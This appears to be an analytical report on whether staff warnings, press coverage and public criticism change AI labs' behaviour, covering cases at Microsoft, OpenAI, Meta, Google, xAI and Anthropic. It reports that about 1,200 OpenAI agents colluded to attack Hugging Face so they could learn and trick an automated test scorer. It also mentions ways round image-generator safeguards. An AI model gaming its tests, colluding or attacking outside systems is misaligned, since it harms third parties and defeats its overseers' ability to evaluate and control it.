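Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's AI image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. The tool ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. In early December 2023 he reported what he thought was a way round the model's safeguards against violent and sexual images, and Microsoft told him to take it up with OpenAI. In mid-December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He said Microsoft's lawyers then told him to delete the letter, which he did.

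At the end of January 2024, just after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread across X, Jones wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. The news site 404 Media had traced some of the images to people using Microsoft's tool, and Microsoft had closed the gaps the site described. On 6 March Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and published the letters. He said he had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to rate the app as unsuitable for children.

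The broadcaster CNBC reported his findings the same day. The prompt "pro-choice" alone had produced demons and violent scenes, and the tool would draw teenagers holding assault rifles. By 8 March Microsoft had blocked "pro-choice" and a few other phrases, and the tool was refusing to show children playing assassins with rifles. CNBC found that a request for a car accident could still produce gory or sexualised pictures. The changes matched the published examples and came within two days of the report, so it is hard to think of another cause besides the publicity.

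Yet Microsoft kept the tool available, against Jones's request. Whether the company had ignored him is also disputed. OpenAI said it had investigated his first report immediately and found that the technique did not get past its safety systems. If that is right, the companies had looked into the original complaint and disagreed with it. A reporter could more easily check Jones's later complaint, about the kind of picture the tool would produce, because anyone could type in the words and look at the results.

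### The memo to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning went higher than any of these. In 2023 Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express.

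Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees at a meeting that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a reprint of a July 2024 New York Times article, reports that they kept it private because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and they believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. After the breach, Aschenbrenner sent his memo to members of the board.

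OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. The company said it did so because he had leaked information, not because of the memo, while he argued that his dismissal was politically motivated. The public learned of the breach and the memo only when the Times published its article, more than a year after staff had heard about the hacker.

It is hard to show that the article changed anything. OpenAI had recently set up a Safety and Security Committee and appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board, but the article mentions both steps, so it can't have caused them. Stuckey joined as chief information security officer that October, and neither newspaper links his appointment to the publicity. Five people told Reuters in 2026 that staff had been warning leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some came to believe that management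 cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

Some of the weaknesses they described sound much like those that had worried Aschenbrenner. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, and anybody with access could read details of projects unrelated to their own. OpenAI answered that it kept its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the store did not contain the numerical values that determine how its models behave. It also said it now reviews the security of its internal tools regularly.

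In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. This was two years after the Times article and a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so the attack is again the more likely cause. Reuters may also have had a small effect. After it asked for comment, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". But in October prosecutors had also charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, which would be reason enough for most companies to review their security.

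### Cases at other companies

Meta is the best example from 2025 outside OpenAI. In April, Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta employees had raised concerns internally about the company's chatbots engaging in sexual role-play. Some had warned that Meta was not protecting underage users. The newspaper's reporters held hundreds of test conversations, some from accounts registered to minors, and found that the bots would continue the role-play even when the user claimed to be a child.

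After the newspaper shared its findings, Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using its main chatbot for sexual role-play. It also restricted explicit conversations in celebrity voices it had paid to use. Meta called the newspaper's testing manufactured and unrepresentative, but it made the changes the results pointed to before the article appeared, and no accident or new law otherwise explains them. The evidence for the private warning is weaker, because readers have only the staff's account of what they said and to whom.

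Anthropic is a possible but weak example from 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, an Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Days later, on 12 September, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities.

The group chat shows that Coxon's colleagues agreed with him, but not that anyone had asked Amodei to slow down and been refused. Amodei had argued for regulation the year before, and staff at several labs had been meeting since the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do. The attack had also contributed to Coxon's decision to resign, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), so the resignation and the essay may share a cause. It is clearer that Coxon's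 public resignation encouraged staff to speak up in private, since six people told reporters that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Did the lab know? | Did it have time? | Did it fail to act? | When did it become public? | Does publicity best explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of model tests | Yes, reporters saw the emails | Yes, months | Yes, according to staff | 29 September 2026 | No, the Hugging Face attack does |
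| OpenAI's bug rewards | No known private complaint | Unclear | Unclear | 29 September 2026 | Possibly |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Partly, leavers had objected to staff handling their exits | Yes, at least weeks | Disputed, OpenAI said a fix had begun | 17 May 2024 | Yes, for the release of people who had signed |
| Microsoft's image generator | Yes | Yes, three months | Disputed | 6 March 2024 | Yes, for a few blocked requests |
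| OpenAI's security after the 2023 breach | Yes, some directors had the memo | Yes, months | Largely, according to staff | July 2024 | No clear change followed |
| Meta's chatbots and minors | Yes, according to staff | Unclear | Yes, according to staff | April 2025 | Yes, for the limits on minors' accounts |
| Anthropic's pace of development | No proof | Unclear | Unclear | September 2026 | Unclear |

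No case passes every test without qualification. The exit agreements, Microsoft's image generator and Meta's chatbots come closest. In all of them the company could easily make the change within days, by blocking a phrase or rewriting a contract, without delaying a model. Monitoring OpenAI's tests, by contrast, would have slowed its releases, and the company acted only after its models had attacked someone.

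Even these partial successes probably make publicity look more effective than it is. People soon forget a warning that reaches the newspapers and changes nothing, because it makes a duller story. Cases in which the lab ignored the press can't pass all the tests, so anyone who collected only the cases that passed would conclude that publicity always works. Aschenbrenner's memo is useful partly because it is a well-documented warning that became public without any obvious result.

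Journalists also tend to look for ignored warnings after something has gone wrong. If OpenAI's models had stayed inside their test environments, the two employees' emails would probably still be unread in the company's archive. Executives at a large lab receive many warnings, some of them mistaken, but people rarely leak emails about dangers that never materialised. Readers therefore see the warnings that executives should have heeded, but don't know how many they were right to reject.

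Some ignored warnings stay private because people are afraid to make them public. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They said they had raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that could be harder for humans to understand or control. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to an outside researcher to disappear. The company said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out. They dispute this and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled.

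The three warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. People have still kept talking to the press. In late November Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at both labs thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI replied that it had already adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

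## What has public criticism changed, and what has it not?

Most critics of AI labs are outsiders with nobody at the company to write to, so their criticism starts in public. Labs have often met some of these critics' demands and almost never met others.

### How public criticism puts pressure on a lab

Bad publicity can drive away a lab's customers. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, days after its chatbot Grok had praised Hitler. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer with a widely read blog, complained about the missing card and said that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build products on Grok. A developer choosing between similar models can easily act on advice like that. Researchers with several job offers may also avoid a lab with a bad name, though it is hard to know how many do. Bad publicity is less of a threat to a company like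 Google, which has hundreds of millions of users who never read about AI safety.

Public criticism also gives regulators and legislators useful information. Few of them have staff who read system cards, so they depend on others to notice what each company has skipped. This changes a lab's conduct slowly, but it can lead to a law that the lab has to obey.

Critics have an easier argument to make when they can quote a lab's own promise, because they only have to show that the company hasn't published something it said it would, not that a model is dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their models before deploying them, and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part. Nobody enforces these commitments, but critics have quoted them ever since.

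Public statements also show people that others share their worry. If forty researchers at a lab each think a launch is rushed but believe they are nearly alone, all forty may reasonably keep quiet. Private conversations could eventually inform them all, but none would know how many of the others had heard. If they all read the same public post, each can raise the subject at work knowing that her colleagues have seen it too. Economists call this shared awareness common knowledge. Public criticism can also create it across companies. Futurism reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic had both criticised xAI over Grok 4, which showed other researchers that people at rival labs expected a system card.

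### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. On 3 April a Google executive said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the production launch. On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken promises it made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a short model card on 16 April. On 28 April it added a 17-page document on specific tests, which mentioned outside testers without naming them.

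PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, kept up the pressure. It called a protest for 30 June, and on 29 August it published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, the signatories wanted Google to do three things:

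- treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it
- publish safety reports on a set timetable for every future release
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that had tested each model, and say when they did so

Google replied that it was already keeping its commitments. But it also named the testers to TIME, though it had not answered an earlier press question about whether it had shared the model with governments. The testers included the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, and the firms Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google added that the institute had received the model only after its release.

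TIME's question about the letter is the most likely reason for that answer. The April card is harder to credit to critics because Google had already said that one would come. Google's next major release is better evidence of a lasting change, because Google published the card and safety results for Gemini 3 when the model came out in November 2025. Mowshowitz welcomed this but complained that the outside testers were still anonymous. On 11 December Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three companies as testers of Gemini 3. In practice, Google gave the critics much of what they wanted, but its reply to the letter included no timetable or new definition of deployment that they could hold it to next time.

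Some AI safety researchers thought the letter's signatories had asked for the wrong thing. They believed most of the danger comes from what a lab does with a model internally, so the public launch is a poor time to ask for a report. Others cared about the delay mainly because it suggested Google had not tested the model thoroughly before releasing it.

### xAI's missing report on Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of 9 July 2025, with a livestream boasting of its test scores, as described in Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Google had published its safety report late, but xAI had published none for Grok 4 or for earlier models. Marks called this "reckless". Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the company did not respond when asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said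 that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

Critics wanted xAI to publish a model card for Grok 4 and the results of its tests of the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, and divides the risks into malicious use and loss of control. The company has kept publishing cards since then. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) are both dated the day the model launched.

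Public criticism probably deserves much of the credit, since xAI had shown little interest in publishing such reports before. But the company may also have been responding to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. At the end of July 2025 it agreed to sign the code's safety chapter, which commits signatories to documenting the risks of their most capable models.

The cards did not persuade critics that xAI had become careful. xAI said that Grok 4 was strong in biology and chemistry, so its safeguards against misuse mattered. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* described the company's plan to ensure that a dangerous model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. That limit may not stop an attacker who keeps rephrasing the question. A year after the launch, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that xAI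 still published no data on whether its models could automate AI research. They also found no procedure linking worrying test results to release decisions.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's critics wanted to know how its models had come to attack Hugging Face. Three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Forlini (2026) collected their questions in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail about the attack and more openness from AI companies about how they use their own models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know how the main AI agent had justified its behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points, including whether the models had colluded.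 OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of their own the same day. Together they answered many of the questions about the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 AI agents had cooperated, exchanging some 70,000 messages. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test without solving the problems. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

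OpenAI's account left out the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents. It also included no code and none of the agents' messages to one another, although its staff had shown examples at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's account, published on 29 July, contained both code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The activity that led to the attack had begun in May, so their analysis did not cover the earlier weeks. No report on one incident could have satisfied Toner's request for openness across the industry.

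OpenAI might well have published something without being asked. Companies often do after a serious breach, and saying less than the victim would have looked odd. The public questions more likely affected what the report covered. Greenblatt's list did not end Redwood's access, since OpenAI asked Redwood to help with the investigation.

### Demands that a lab stop

Critics who have asked labs to stop building more powerful models have had much less success. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The institute asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the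 letter.

No major lab agreed to the pause the letter called for. Sam Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, though he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI in July.

The letter may still have made the subject easier to raise. About two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But several of them had talked about such risks for years, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

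The organisers of the 2023 letter could not accuse the labs of breaking a promise, because no lab had promised to stop. Anthropic later committed, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic now promised only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. One wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar commitments.

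The argument for such conditions is that a careful lab that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. The reviewers replied that if every lab makes its safeguards depend on its rivals, all the labs can end up lowering their safeguards together. In July the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, which is different from promising to stop alone.

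By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everybody could verify. Neither company said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. Both have therefore accepted part of the 2023 letter's argument while declining to go first. OpenAI suspended some training that August, but only after its own models had attacked another company.

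### What happened to companies that received bad grades

The Future of Life Institute also publishes regular grades in its AI Safety Index, which has come out four times since December 2024. For each edition, a panel of outside experts judged companies on matters such as risk testing, safety frameworks and openness. The institute uses the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. In the table, the 2024 scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the July 2025 grades from Asianet Newsable, and the December 2025 scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

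| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.11) | F | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
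| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |

The three leading labs improved a good deal in the first year and then stalled. Meta's score has doubled, while xAI's has fallen below where it started, despite its new system cards. If bad grades shamed companies into better behaviour, xAI and DeepSeek should have improved the most.

Even the improvements are hard to interpret. The review panel has changed a little, and in 2026 the institute added measures of military use and of how companies handle serious incidents, which may have lowered some scores. The reviewers work mainly from public documents and can't verify what companies tell them, so a lab can raise its grade by publishing more. The institute itself linked the newest safety frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

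Whistleblowing policies are the best place to look for an effect of public criticism, because the Future of Life Institute specifically asked companies to publish them. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that in July 2025 only OpenAI had done so, and only after reporters had exposed its non-disparagement clauses. A year later, Anthropic had also published its policy, and Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details of theirs.

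Besides the index, Anthropic faced pressure from AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. That July, AIWI had started a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with more than 35 signatories. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the group as lobbying both publicly and privately, so Anthropic's decision can't be credited to publicity alone. Publishing a policy is also easier than following it. In 2026 the index's reviewers gave Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

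### What public criticism costs

Harsh public criticism may make people less willing to listen. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, safety researcher Andrew Critch (2023) recalled that between about 2015 and 2020, many AI safety advocates had been very rude to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Critch thought LeCun's public arguments about AI risk had become worse since then and blamed LeCun's opponents for much of the decline. This is one person's recollection, and LeCun may simply have disagreed with his critics more strongly as the subject became prominent. Critch had signed the pause letter himself, so he was not opposed to criticism in general.

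Critch also worried about critics piling on one lab. In 2023 OpenAI was an easy target because it released products and said a lot about its plans, and he feared that other companies would learn to say less. Critics often choose convenient targets. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London. OpenAI had published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no parliamentarians wrote to OpenAI about it. Companies that publish almost nothing may be criticized less because critics have less to examine.

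Another drawback of public criticism is that its mistakes give a lab something to deny. Some of xAI's critics first said that it had published no safety tests of Grok 4, and then that it had run none. Hendrycks could deny the second claim without explaining why the results were unpublished. Smaller errors are common but matter less. For example, TIME and Fortune both dated the May 2024 Seoul summit to February.

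#### OpenAI's subpoenas

Critics can also face legal costs. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit that Musk had brought over its restructuring, OpenAI used the case to subpoena documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. They included the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had served papers at his home. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

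Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode denied taking money from him. Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute a decade earlier, so the question had some basis. But OpenAI had also asked Encode for documents about a California AI safety bill, which had little obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. Legal advice is an expense for a small charity even if it has nothing to hide, and that may make other groups more cautious. The Information reported that another, unnamed company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its whistleblowing campaign.

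After the subpoenas, the institute continued to grade OpenAI, and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, was one of the seven reviewers in 2026. OpenAI could reasonably object to a reviewer it had encountered in a legal dispute, although the panel still ranked the company second.

#### Would stricter accuracy make criticism weaker?

Some people in AI safety think their colleagues have been too gentle with the labs. They argue that researchers who saw the labs as friends kept advising and working for them, and that openly treating the labs as opponents would have made everyone's position clearer. Others reply that strict standards needn't soften criticism. They think a community's criticism is more effective when its members check their claims, because readers and labs then have more reason to take the next complaint seriously.

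PauseAI's campaign against Google gives this argument some support. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the group set out a dated timeline and accused Google of violating the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment and explicitly breaking its promise to explain whether governments were involved in testing. The second accusation was narrower and easier to check, and Google later told TIME about government involvement in testing.

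Outside critics should not have to prove that a lab's tests are inadequate before they complain, because the lab usually holds the evidence. Critics of xAI could not have met that standard, because the company had published no tests. They could accurately say that the report was missing, and that was enough reason to ask for it.

### Why labs disclose more readily than they stop

A lab can satisfy a demand for disclosure by assigning a few people to write a document, and it can choose what to leave out and keep its launch date. Critics can easily see whether the document exists, so refusing to publish it is embarrassing, and publishing it quickly ends the story. Stopping development would be a much bigger sacrifice, and any lab can point to competitors who would carry on.

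Citing a lab's specific promise helps critics when the promise is easy to keep. Google had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and mainly had to tell people about the tests. Anthropic could have lost its position in the industry by keeping its pledge to pause, and it rewrote the pledge. If critics succeed in holding labs to their promises, labs may promise less next time. This is one reason the index's reviewers put some hope in legislation, such as an Illinois law that requires independent audits, since a company can't amend a law when it becomes inconvenient.

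## Do policymakers read silence as endorsement?

Legislators are unlikely to pass laws like that unless they think AI is dangerous, and most rely on experts to tell them whether it is. Many of the best-informed experts work at the labs and raise their worries only in private. A legislator who hears nothing from them might conclude that they aren't worried, assume that their employers won't let them speak, or never think about them at all.

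### The 2025 argument about speaking out

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Bagiński and Buteau addressed people who had joined the labs hoping to make AI safer. They wrote that many of these people thought the race between the labs was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or in people losing control of their future, and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Bagiński and Buteau urged them to say so publicly, and to add that a saner world would agree not to build such dangerous systems until people knew how to do it safely.

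The lab employees who replied were divided. One who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable wrote that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. Another, at OpenAI, thought the chance of AI killing everyone in the next few decades was tiny, and opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits. Some staff may keep quiet about the danger because they agree with him.

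Nate Soares supported the post. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a global ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thought policymakers were confused about whether the race and its dangers were real, partly because people at the labs never said the world would be better off without the race. Labs do say AI is risky, but Soares argued that a lab that believed this could also ask governments to shut down every lab, including itself, and explain that it carried on only because its competitors would. He found the absence of such a statement conspicuous, and said several elected officials had reacted the same way.

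Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and governments would probably carry it out badly, so he preferred to use his influence on something more achievable. He also doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter when a scientist as famous as Geoffrey Hinton was already warning of the danger and the labs' chief executives were not asking anyone to stop them. He would have been shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees had joined in. He thought that even if half the safety staff did, others would sincerely disagree, and policymakers would still see experts arguing.

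Nanda also objected that if safety researchers embarrass a lab, its senior people may come to see them as radical troublemakers. He thought he could do more good by influencing those people directly. Soares agreed that a little-known researcher might do better to argue inside the company. He was more concerned about researchers who go on podcasts, talk hopefully about their technical work, and never mention that they find the whole situation alarming. Nanda conceded that people who took his own interviews as a full account of his views might draw the wrong conclusions. He thought this was a real drawback, but one worth accepting.

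A former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who had once agreed with Nanda now sided with Soares. He had come to see fear of bad publicity as herd behaviour, in which very few people act on their own beliefs and almost everyone watches what everyone else is watching. On this view, staff who work quietly for change may reinforce the taboo against speaking honestly. He recalled being afraid to talk publicly at OpenAI even when he hardly minded whether he left, and in hindsight he often couldn't name anything concrete he should have feared. Nanda answered that most safety staff have no public profile, so their colleagues wouldn't notice whether they had spoken. He thought a frank comment in a company-wide chat would be more visible.

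Soares was mostly thinking about governments and Nanda about executives, so both could be right. A researcher who speaks out might inform legislators but lose influence at work. How much the legislators would learn depends on how they had interpreted her silence.

### What a legislator should learn from silence

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives, gives an exact answer under simple assumptions. Suppose a legislator thinks a particular researcher is as likely to be alarmed as not. Alarmed researchers speak publicly with probability *a*, and researchers who aren't alarmed never claim to be. If the researcher says nothing, then:

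odds of alarm after silence = odds of alarm before × (1 − *a*)

If half of alarmed researchers speak, *a* is 0.5 and the odds fall from 1:1 to 0.5:1, so the legislator should put the probability that this researcher is alarmed at 33 percent. If only one in twenty speaks, *a* is 0.05, the odds fall to 0.95:1, and the probability is about 49 percent. Her estimate barely changes in this case because nearly everyone would have stayed silent anyway.

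Silence misleads her when she underrates the pressure on researchers to keep quiet and so sets *a* too high. If she assumes that half of worried researchers would speak up when only one in twenty does, she ends up at 33 percent when she should be at 49. Nanda thinks audiences should never expect a large company's representatives to speak their minds fully, which amounts to advising her to assume that *a* is small. Soares would rather make *a* larger, so that she doesn't have to guess.

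As *a* grows and it becomes normal for worried staff to speak, those who don't will look unworried, even if they stay quiet for private reasons such as a visa or a sick child.

When few people speak, a public warning should affect a policymaker much more than silence does. Suppose that one alarmed researcher in twenty speaks out, and that one unworried researcher in a hundred sounds the same alarm for some other reason, such as to get attention. A warning then multiplies the odds that the researcher is alarmed by five, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 83 percent. The effect is smaller when someone could easily say the same thing without believing it. A chief executive who calls his product dangerously powerful may be advertising it. He has much less reason to ask the government to shut his company down, which is why Soares thinks that request would be so informative.

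#### Many silences, one press office

A hundred silent researchers would tell a legislator much more than one if each had decided independently whether to speak, but they may not if a shared constraint kept them all quiet. Suppose a lab's researchers are either all alarmed or all calm, and she again starts at even odds. In one case, each alarmed researcher independently has a 5 percent chance of speaking. In the other, there is an 80 percent chance that the company's media policy keeps everybody quiet, and if it doesn't, each alarmed researcher has a 25 percent chance of speaking. Any one alarmed researcher has a 5 percent chance of speaking in both cases.

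| Researchers who stay silent | Probability of alarm if each decides independently | Probability of alarm if one policy may cover them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 20 | 26% | 44% |
| 100 | Under 1% | 44% |

If the researchers all work under the same policy, the probability barely changes after the first few silences. All hundred may be quiet for the same reason, so the legislator has in effect observed the policy once and learned very little about the researchers. She would learn more from silence among staff at several labs with different rules.

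Real media policies resemble the second version. Nanda said that large companies tend to let staff talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them not to supply a damaging headline. Press departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and hosts usually agree because they want to interview other employees later. Employees who break the rules will probably lose permission to give interviews, though Nanda thought a lab would be unlikely to fire anyone for a single remark. Contracts have a similar effect. The Hill reported on a 2024 letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. Legislators who read about the letter had good reason to treat the silence of other staff as weak evidence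 of endorsement.

### What officials actually make of it

Very little direct evidence shows whether policymakers read silence as endorsement. The closest is Soares's conversations with elected officials, but he is campaigning for a ban, he didn't name the officials, and when Nanda asked for more detail about what they said, he replied with a point about culture inside the labs. He also reported that people in policy circles answer a lab's warnings by saying that its staff clearly don't believe them and would behave differently if they did. These people were drawing conclusions from the labs' actions much more than from anyone's silence. A researcher who speaks out and then goes back to work on the next model would not fully answer their objections.

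In the summer of 2026 the founder of a French think tank that briefs ministers and international organisations estimated that at least a third of the policymakers he had met in international forums had never had a conversation about advanced AI escaping human control. He acknowledged that he had a stake in the argument. Those policymakers can't read lab researchers' silence as endorsement, because they don't know there is anything for the researchers to be silent about. In the US Congress, about 40 members, or 7 percent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

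He also found that officials discounted what the labs did say. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, people in ministers' offices asked him whether it was just hype. He had to tell them that the company was good at marketing but the trend was real. Some AI policy specialists think many officials have heard the warnings and dismissed them, in some countries because they see talk of AGI as an American imperial project. More statements by American lab employees might not help much in those countries.

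Officials' public remarks since then show that they notice and cite experts who speak out. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, arguing for a ban on superintelligence, told the Senate that many of the world's most knowledgeable people say humans can't control AI. But no official seems to have said on the record that the silence of lab staff reassured them. A legislator may have been reassured without noticing, and one who did notice would be unlikely to say so publicly.

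#### Evidence from climate science

Research on climate change offers an indirect test, because for years much of the public wrongly thought that scientists disagreed about its cause. In a US survey that Ding Ding, Edward Maibach and colleagues published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2011, people who believed scientists disagreed about global warming were less certain that it was happening and less supportive of climate policy. That is only a correlation, and people who dislike climate policy may prefer to believe experts are split.

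Experiments deal with this problem by telling some people about the scientific consensus and not others. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015 that perceived agreement acts as a "gateway belief". In their account, people who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree become more convinced and more worried, which makes them more willing to support action. The effect on support for policy is small, however. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. Telling people about the consensus greatly improved their estimates of how many scientists agreed, and slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it. It did not directly increase their support for public action.

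If AI is similar, learning that lab staff are alarmed should change people's beliefs about expert opinion much more than their views on which laws to pass. The comparison is loose, though, because these studies surveyed the general public, while legislators must consider advisers, donors and party leaders. Climate scientists also overwhelmingly agree about the cause of warming, whereas the replies to Bagiński and Buteau showed that AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what to do about it, so an honest report of their opinions would sound much less decisive.

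### When outside organisations hold back

Labs can't fire people who work for think tanks and campaign groups, so legislators have less reason to expect these groups to hide their worries. An official will reasonably assume that *a* in the formula is high for an organisation whose purpose is to warn people about AI. If its submission to a consultation doesn't mention extinction, she will probably conclude that the organisation isn't very worried about it. Its silence is therefore more misleading than a lab researcher's.

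The French founder described a joint submission to an international consultation, drafted by about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for international "red lines" on AI. It referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks but named none of them, not even cyberattacks. The drafters hoped to start a discussion with officials, and feared that those who disagreed with one named risk would stop reading. After hesitating for two weeks, his own group declined to sign and sent a submission that named the risks. His group had done something similar when it removed the page about risks from its website to look more respectable, a decision he now regrets.

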